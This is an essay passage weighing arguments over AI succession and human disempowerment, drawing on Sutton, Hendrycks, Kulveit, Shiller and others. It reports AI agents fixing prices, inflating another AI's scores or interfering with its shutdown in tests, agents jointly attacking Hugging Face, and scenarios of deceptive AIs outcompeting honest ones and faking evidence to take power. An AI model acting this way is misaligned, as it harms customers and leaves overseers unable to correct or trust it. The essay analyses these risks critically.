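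In his debate with Sutton, Blaise Agüera y Arcas doubted that smarter beings tend to exterminate others. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a wish to kill, but it is less reassuring about neglect. Dutch sailors reached Mauritius in 1598, and within about a century hunting, forest clearance and the animals that ships brought had wiped out the dodo, though nobody had planned it. Also, only one species on Earth has human-level technology, so there are very few past cases from which to judge what a smarter one would do.

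### Competition among many AIs

AIs that kept one another in check could still leave people worse off, because each would have to keep up with its rivals. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines how this could end. Companies adopt software that manages staff and makes decisions, and those without it fall behind. The automated companies start trading mostly with one another, faster than any banker or regulator can follow. They sell people wonderful products at very low prices and give their former workers generous pensions, so no court can find that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realize that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on the companies too much to stop them.

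Critch tells the story three ways, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether the banks keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold back one person. Similarly, correcting one company's AI might achieve little while the competition that pushed it continued.

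One weak point in the story is that an AI that faithfully served its company's shareholders should warn them that they were running out of air. The most likely reason it wouldn't is that the boards had told their AIs to act too fast for discussion because rival boards had done the same. Keeping people alive would also cost only a small fraction of a vastly richer economy, so disaster would happen only if companies refused to pay even that. People could prevent it by making every company pay, but they would need an authority able to enforce the rule.

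Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would also change what the AIs are like. He imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will sometimes do better. If it started with 1 percent of the market and its share relative to the law-abiding AI's grew by 5 percent a month, the two would be level after about eight years. Customers who kept choosing the better performer would have produced a dishonest economy without anyone having designed it.

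This process depends on who chooses. Dog breeders selected for animals that obey people, and customers who valued honesty could likewise select for honest AI if they could recognize it. Inspectors could also stop the dishonest AI in the example from gaining ground by catching and shutting down 5 percent of its copies each month. Hendrycks recommends regulation and institutions that encourage cooperation. His argument is therefore strongest against competition without enforcement.

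Hendrycks also expects AIs to cooperate, but mostly with one another. People help others who can help them in return, and they rarely make such bargains with ravens. Once people had as little to offer AIs as ravens have to offer people, AIs could run a thriving cooperative society that excluded people.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if no AI seeks power. They argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people's work and money. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of its income goes to workers, so companies have to please people as customers and pay them as employees. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Those with oil revenue to live on need taxpayers less and tend to listen to them less, and a government that lived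 on taxes from AI companies might listen to its citizens less too.

A dictator also needs soldiers who will obey him. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives, but machines would not, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began. In the terms of the prisoner's dilemma, citizens could no longer lower the government's payoff from conflict.

A government with obedient AI might be far harder to remove than any earlier tyranny, which supports Sutton's warning that central control can be abused. Anyone who wants people to control AI has to make sure that the rest of the population can still control those people. But dividing power among many companies and countries would not prevent the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A manager replaces her staff with AI because a competitor did, her customers prefer the lower price, and her government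 approves because other countries do.

One institution may also be unable to make up for another's failure. If the state supported everyone whose job had disappeared, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but most economic activity no longer involves them, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get necessities. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

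Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would give in so quietly. He objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and omit the strikes, political movements and changes of attitude that have redirected technologies before. People also react to what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank's collapse cause it by withdrawing their money. He thinks the expectation of superintelligence could produce an abrupt social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any such machine existed.

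Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture against it. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early years of automation, because strikes and tax revolts work while employers need the workers and the state needs the taxes. People would therefore have to win lasting protections before automation weakened this leverage. Jedlička also expects major social conflict, so even successful resistance might be far from peaceful.

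### How AI agents cooperate in experiments

Current AI agents can cooperate with people, though how well depends on small details. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had models play ten-round games against one another, simple programs and people. OpenAI's GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, but if its opponent cheated once, it never cooperated again. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes. It also coordinated better with people when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

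In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University found that a model that reasons before answering was less generous than one that answers directly. Each player had 100 points and could keep them or put them into a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. In a group of four, everyone ends with 200 points if all contribute, but each contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100, so a selfish player keeps its points. GPT-4o, which answers directly, contributed 96 percent of the time. OpenAI's o1, which reasons first, correctly worked out the selfish choice and contributed only 20 percent of the time. A capable reasoner might cooperate more in a long relationship, where cooperation can benefit it, but the result is a reason not to assume that smarter agents will be more cooperative.

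Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. In a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending-machine business and persuaded competing AIs to fix prices with it. The customers would have been better off if the AIs had refused to cooperate. Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, so the test doesn't show what it would do unprompted.

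In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Nicholas Crispino, Vincent Siu and colleagues tested whether AIs would protect one another. They gave seven models from several companies ordinary tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown, such as grading an AI that would be switched off if its score was too low. Nobody asked the models to protect the other AI, but they sometimes inflated its score or interfered with the shutdown. How often they did so varied greatly between models and set-ups. The scenarios were artificial, and the models may have been imitating the loyalty described in human writing. But anyone who relies on AIs to police one another has to allow for the possibility that they will protect one another instead.

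Outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents jointly attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack shows that AIs can join forces on their own initiative, and that having many agents does not ensure that some will stop the rest. But these agents all worked for one company on the same kind of task, so the attack does not show that AIs with different owners and goals would unite against people.

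## Would succession be good?

Even if AIs or augmented humans took the leading role in the world without anyone dying violently, the result could be a loss. Sutton expects a gain, largely because he sees succession as the next stage in a history that runs from dust to stars, planets, life and design.

### What evolution can justify

Whatever comes next in such a history will not necessarily be an improvement. The tumor cells that survive chemotherapy have outcompeted the ones that died, and the patient is worse off. Natural selection also produced wasps whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars, because the habit helps the wasps reproduce. Charles Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray in 1860 that he could not believe a benevolent God had designed them.

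Hendrycks makes the same point about AI when he warns that competition would favor deceitful agents. He thinks this selection could be very fast because an AI can edit and copy its own code. He imagines millions or billions of AI generations within one human lifetime, so the first designers' intentions would soon have little influence.

Some successionists embrace the process anyway. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he describes it as a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems. He also claims that physics favors matter that captures more energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). But few people would call a wildfire progress, even though it does this faster than the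 forest it burns.

Sutton could give a better reply. He says the universe is passing from replication to design, and a designer can aim at something good, which natural selection cannot. This would answer Hendrycks if designers were free to choose. But when designers compete, customers and generals select among their designs much as natural selection acts on animals, and an AI that designs other AIs would face the same pressure. Successionists can also point out that selection gave people love and curiosity, so it sometimes produces things worth having. Hendrycks accepts that altruism can evolve, but he doubts that what produced it in humans would make AIs kind to people. The history of the universe therefore can't settle whether to welcome AI successors, because that depends on what they would be like.

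### A civilization with nobody in it

The successors might be brilliant but feel nothing. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a society full of economic and technological marvels but with no conscious beings to enjoy them, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. Competition could produce such a society if having experiences uses energy without helping agents work, because agents without experiences would outcompete those that have them.

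Sutton expects power to go to the most intelligent agents, whether or not they feel anything, so his prediction allows for a future in which nobody does. He values the universe partly for being interesting, but that requires someone to find it interesting. Sigal Samuel argues in Vox that things have value only to someone, not independently of anyone.

The British cosmologist Martin Rees holds a view close to Sutton's. Daniel Faggella, who hosts The Trajectory and interviewed both men for the same series, writes in *Martin Rees* that Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and designed intelligence. According to Faggella, Rees thinks people should step aside if the new minds are conscious, a condition missing from Sutton's view.

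Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that only a living central nervous system can produce pain, joy and love, and that nobody can manufacture or simulate one. He thinks that without these feelings, an AI's ethics would be as unreliable as a psychopath's. He describes vividly how fear and love involve the whole body, but he doesn't show that only a nervous system could produce them. His argument also leaves room for augmented humans, who would keep their nervous systems.

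The philosopher Derek Shiller takes the opposite view in his paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. Engineers already copy the main functions of neurons with growing success. If they could copy all of them and connect the copies in the right way, the resulting creature would act as people do, and there would be considerable pressure to think that it also felt as they do.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, collected expert forecasts on the question. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people, mostly philosophers, AI researchers and specialists in digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They told the respondents to count only systems whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that such minds are possible in principle, and a 73 percent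 chance that someone will eventually create one. By date, the median chances were:

| Created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already take digital minds seriously. But they cite a larger 2025 survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher and the median member of the American public both gave a 50% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2050. The agreement among the three groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because there is no accepted test for experience in a machine and they may all be guessing.

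Caviola and Saad found that 89 percent of their respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Machines able to run much of the world might therefore exist before any machine could feel. The respondents also thought simulated brains were the most likely kind of system to support experience in principle, although they expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system. Sutton is building a learning agent rather than a simulated brain.

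Consciousness would not be enough to make succession good, because conscious minds can suffer. Caviola and Saad's respondents disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives on balance, though they leaned slightly toward yes. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its creation. If their lives were bad, the total suffering would be enormous.

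This uncertainty is a reason to wait. Suppose a human-run future is worth 1, a future run by happy, conscious successors is worth 10, and one run by unfeeling machines is worth 0. If the successors have a 50 percent chance of being conscious and happy, handing over now is worth 5 on average, which is more than keeping humans in charge. But if people wait until they can tell which kind of machine they have built, they can hand over only in the good case, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 on average. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay reduces the future's value by more than about 9 percent, and even a thousand years would be a tiny part of a future lasting millions of years.

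A successionist could reply that a reliable test may never exist, in which case waiting gains nothing. This objection is fair, but it hardly supports succession without a test.

The same reasoning could persuade an AI to spare people. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, argues among other things that the AI will later know much more than it does now and may then find reasons to preserve humanity. It could not easily act on those reasons if it had already let people die out.

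### Who gets a say

Jan Kulveit, lead author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, objects in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that nobody has asked the billions of people now alive whether they want successors. He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to bring about succession against their wishes are force and trickery. He also thinks people today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might come after them.

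Successionists can answer that major changes have never required everyone's consent. Nobody voted on the printing press or the steam engine, and if every person had a veto, nothing would change. People who refuse succession also impose their choice on others, including anyone who would like to merge with a machine. This is a good reply to a demand for unanimous consent, but societies can protect people without giving each of them a veto. A majority that votes to build a railway must still pay the people whose land it takes, and it may not kill them. Extinction, or a permanent loss of self-government, should face a much higher bar than a railway because nobody could reverse it.

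Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, and Shiller describes how the replacement of humans could be voluntary. Shiller wants no force or suicides. People would choose to have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be smaller than the last. The final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Shiller would not bar anyone from having biological children.

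Without that bar, voluntary succession could give machines the leading role, but it would probably never end biological humanity, because practically everybody would have to keep choosing artificial children. If 99 percent of people did so and the remaining 80 million kept having three children per couple, that group would grow by half in every generation. If they had room, they would pass eight billion within 12 generations, or about 350 years.

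Losing the leading role would still be a loss for many people. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes AI dominating people from what he calls disenfranchisement, in which AI merely plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. In such a world, a woman might keep her house, health and pension and still object that people like her no longer decided anything important.

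Agreement can also mean very little, depending on how people reach it. Kulveit warns against confusing an AI's power to persuade with progress in moral philosophy. He says some personas of ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model, have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. If people voted for succession after years of conversation with much more persuasive machines, the vote would not show that they had chosen freely. Sutton's condition would mean more if he said how people should decide and whether they could later change their minds.

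### Taking humanity's side

Samuel recounts that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The charge is that preferring humans merely because they are human is a prejudice like racism.

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected this comparison in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans matter more or less than other beings, so people do not need to justify caring about one another from such a point of view. When a rescuer explains that there is a human being in the burning house, nobody asks why that is a reason. He thought that racists, by contrast, usually feel they have to give a further reason, such as a false claim about the people they look down on.

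Williams then imagined wise and benevolent aliens who govern humans and conclude, for good reasons, that removing humans would be better. He thought the proper question would then be "Which side are you on?" His argument implies that no one can take the point of view of the universe, so when Sutton tries to, he is still a human being who would like the universe to be as interesting as possible.

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, defends a similar loyalty in *Why I am not a successionist*. She would rather have humanity's actual descendants spread over the planets than have an AI replace humanity, even if the descendants spread more slowly and achieved less by some objective measure. She would accept building a worthy AI successor only if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

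The best successionist reply is that loyalty has limits. A father may rescue his own daughter first, but he may not take food from the neighbors' children to give her luxuries. Likewise, if digital minds can suffer, people may favor humans only up to a point. But that limit applies to how people treat minds that already exist, and doesn't oblige anyone to create such minds or put them in charge.

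Williams's question also has a weakness. A slave owner could have asked an abolitionist which side he was on, and the right answer would have been the slaves' side. Loyalty to a group is a reason for action only if the group's cause is tolerable. Humans' cause, which is to stay alive and govern themselves, is much better than the slave owners' was.

Partiality toward one's own group is also a problem for both camps. If people may put people first, then by the same reasoning AIs with their own society could put AIs first, and people would have little basis for objecting. Creating a powerful group with its own loyalties is therefore risky, and Sutton comes close to recommending this when he proposes treating some AIs as citizens.

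Successionists do not have to want total replacement, though. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* compares civilizations with forests. He would be delighted if a far better forest existed somewhere, and would happily replace many poor forests with it, but not all of them, because he also values variety. On this view, people could welcome a digital civilization and still insist that the human one survive beside it, although humanity might count as one of the poor forests that could be replaced.

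### What a descendant has to inherit

Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, agrees that machines could be offspring but thinks it depends on what they are like. They should perceive and deal with the world much as people do, share a good part of human values, and have similar interests and plans. Neither genes nor a childhood matters on this test. Danaher would also like artificial offspring to be much less prone to disease than people, so that they are more likely to survive.

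Danaher's argument is about people alive today. It draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in which you will live a normal life but know that a disaster will kill everyone else 30 days after you die. Scheffler thinks this knowledge would drain much of the value from what you do now. Danaher infers that our lives get some of their meaning from the lives that will follow ours, and that those later lives only have to be human-like. If artificial beings are more likely to survive than biological children, people have a reason to create them. He does not claim that this reason outweighs all others.

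Danaher gives the example of someone who spends her life finding a cure for cancer, whose work would lose some of its meaning if no one were left to need it. The example is a problem for his argument, because artificial offspring that never fell ill would not need the cure either. A novelist's work might keep more of its meaning if the offspring enjoyed novels. How much meaning such successors could preserve therefore depends on how many human needs and tastes they kept.

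Sutton's agents might keep few of them, since they would learn so little from people. Language models learn much more from people. At an event that Faggella organized, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. But a system can learn everything people wrote about their children without caring about children.

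Panickssery judges successors by how they come about. Humans evolved from apes through an unbroken line of parents and children. She asks the reader to imagine that chimpanzees raised llamas for meat, and that the llamas became intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilized the chimpanzees and took over the planet. The llamas might be better than the chimpanzees in every way, but nobody would call them the chimpanzees' descendants. By this standard, augmented humans would count as humanity's descendants, but Sutton's learning agents would not.

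A successionist could reply that adopted children are family without being biological descendants. This is a good answer to anyone who insists on biology, and it fits Sutton's picture of AIs raised among people. Adoption works, however, because parents take in a child and pass on something of their way of life, and even then the child isn't entitled to move them out of their home. Kinship might give people a reason to care about AIs and be proud of them, but showing that AIs should inherit the world, especially while people are still living in it, would take a further argument.

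### Conditions for handing over

Several writers accept that succession could be good and try to specify when. Faggella calls an AI a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that people would prefer it to take charge of the future. In talks and interviews he stresses that the successor should be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, meaning that it keeps developing and creating new kinds of value on its own. In September 2025 he told an audience at the New York Academy of Sciences that consciousness is a flame and humanity the torch that carries it, but perhaps not the best torch. He does not approve of every handover, and in *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), a conversation recorded that January, he and the writer Robert Wright discussed succession scenarios to avoid.

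Sutton's research comes close to the second trait, inventiveness, since he wants agents that never stop learning and that set their own subproblems, but he offers nothing on the first, consciousness. Neither trait includes kindness, so a successor with both could still discard the people who built it.

Shiller asks for more than Faggella does. He assumes that people will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty and irrational bias. His argument then runs as follows:

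1. It is wrong to gain a little now at a great cost to future generations, even if our choice changes who will be born.
2. There is no good reason to treat benefits differently from harms, so we should also accept a small cost now to make future generations much better off.
3. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans while using the same resources more efficiently.
4. If replacing humanity is cheap enough for people now alive, it is therefore the good and decent thing to do.

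The first step is easy to accept. People who burn coal today affect which couples meet and when they have children, so the victims of a warmer climate may owe their existence to the burning, but it still seems wrong to leave them a ruined world. The second step is less secure. Many philosophers think that improving people's lives matters but that creating additional happy people does not, and on that view nobody wrongs a creature by never creating it. Shiller could answer that the choice is between two populations, and one or the other will exist. That works if humans would otherwise have had children, but it still gives no weight to what those parents want, beyond the cost to their welfare.

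The argument is also hard to limit to humans. Shiller finds it about equally plausible that people should eradicate animal life to make room for better artificial lives. If engineers later designed happier machines, the first successors would have to make way for them too.

Sutton's view does not supply most of what Shiller's argument requires. Shiller's designers choose the traits of the creatures they build, whereas Sutton wants minds to discover nearly everything for themselves. Sutton also gives no reason to think that his agents would have better lives than people, rather than just being more intelligent. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) writes that the only morally compelling reason to seek posthuman life is the claim that it would be better, and he questions that claim. He is addressing the case for transforming humans, so his challenge applies to the part of Sutton's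 forecast about augmented humans.

In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Paul Christiano separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether an AI can suffer, in which case people should not mistreat it. The second is whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second, just as they can want a prisoner treated humanely without wanting him to hold public office. Sutton's warnings about slavery bear on the first question, and he uses his comparison with children to answer both.

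Christiano does not rule out handing the future to an unaligned AI. He is drawn to a version of the golden rule, under which an AI would have a better claim to the future if it would have been generous to us had our positions been reversed. Sutton proposes no such test. Applying the test would require good evidence about how the AI behaves when it holds power, and a capable AI that wanted the future would have a strong reason to fake that evidence.

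Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked on AI risk, is the most sympathetic to Sutton's mood but also the most reluctant to hand control to AIs. In his 2024 essays on otherness and control, he writes about a man who loved grizzly bears and lived among them until one killed him, and argues that people can meet AIs with curiosity and respect without assuming that they are safe. He also worries about the wish to control everything. If slightly different values make an AI dangerous, they might make other people dangerous too, and that reasoning could justify taking power from everyone. He prefers to rely partly on the norms that let people with different values live together, such as respect for one another's boundaries, while still preventing AIs from seizing control.

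That is close to Sutton's decentralized cooperation, but Carlsmith adds a condition. According to Faggella's *Joe Carlsmith*, he hopes for a successor that is a wiser, AI-powered civilization. Kulveit similarly thinks people are far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually and together, and that if a much wiser humanity decided to hand over after reflection, this would be very different from losing the future to competition now. Sutton doesn't ask for time to become wiser before the handover. If that time were long enough, he and Carlsmith might not disagree about much.

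### Does its appeal count against it?

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* is mostly about why the view spreads, whether or not it is true. Kulveit starts from the discomfort of people who are speeding up AI while knowing the arguments that it could be catastrophic. Even if all goes well, human achievements may come to matter less, which is sad. People also like to be on the winning side, and they have learned to associate technology with progress. A belief that relieves this discomfort spreads more easily, and successionism casts the builder as a hero on the right side of history and promises a good future. Kulveit's list of ideas it can draw on includes Sutton's comparison of AIs with children and Moravec's "mind children".

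An explanation like this cannot show that a belief is false. A man may trust his business partner because suspecting him would be painful, and the partner may still be honest. But if the man would have trusted him whatever the evidence, his trust doesn't show that the partner is honest, and we would have to check the accounts. Similarly, if Kulveit is right, the fact that many AI researchers accept succession is poor evidence that it would be good, but their arguments would still need an answer.

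The explanation also applies to other views. Kulveit mentions that some people ease the same tension by saying that it is better for the good guys to build AGI, or that the risk is not very high. A safety researcher who believes she is saving the world can also see herself as a hero. Comparing how comforting these beliefs are would not settle the dispute.

It is unclear how well Kulveit's account fits Sutton. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people who are close to AGI in time and in their social circle. Sutton works on AGI but does not predict that it is imminent. Moravec published his version of the succession idea decades ago, when no laboratory was close to building such a machine. Discomfort about today's race cannot explain that, though it might explain why the idea has become popular now.

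Kulveit makes a stronger objection in his appendix, to the arguments themselves. He says that successionists often defend a modest claim, that some form of succession may happen and may even be desirable, and then act as if they had established a bold one, that the forms likely to happen without intervention are good. Sutton is open to this criticism, since he encourages people to be positive about succession without saying which of its very different forms he means.

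### How many people would accept it

The figures that circulate on support for succession are weak evidence. In 2023 Andrew Critch wrote, from memory of private conversations, that more than 5 percent of the AI professionals he had discussed human extinction with thought it would be morally acceptable for AI to cause it, and about another 5 percent thought it would be good. He gave no sample size or standard question wording, and the people who discuss extinction with him are not typical of the field.

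Other evidence is no firmer. Panickssery has the impression that a large fraction of AI safety researchers would endorse replacing humanity with a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI. Faggella told a guest speaker in New York that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with the speaker's wish to keep AI as a tool. The audience had been invited to an event about worthy successors, though it included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Samuel thinks the average person would probably find the attendees' views repugnant, but she cites no poll.

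Polls on related questions suggest that she is right. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Someone who favors a careful succession could also want to wait for that proof, so the poll does not measure support for succession itself.

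In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence. The optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks AI can't be controlled in the long run, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. The podcast's guests are not a random sample, but the analysis suggests that in most of the public argument about AI risk, both sides take the value of human survival for granted. Better forecasts could narrow their disagreement, but would do less to settle a dispute with someone who, like Sutton, could accept humanity's end if it made the universe better.

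A useful survey would need to ask separately about merger, rule by AI, replacement and extinction, because someone who would accept a brain implant might be horrified by the other three. It would also need to specify whether the successors were conscious, whether they treated people well, and whether anyone had a choice.
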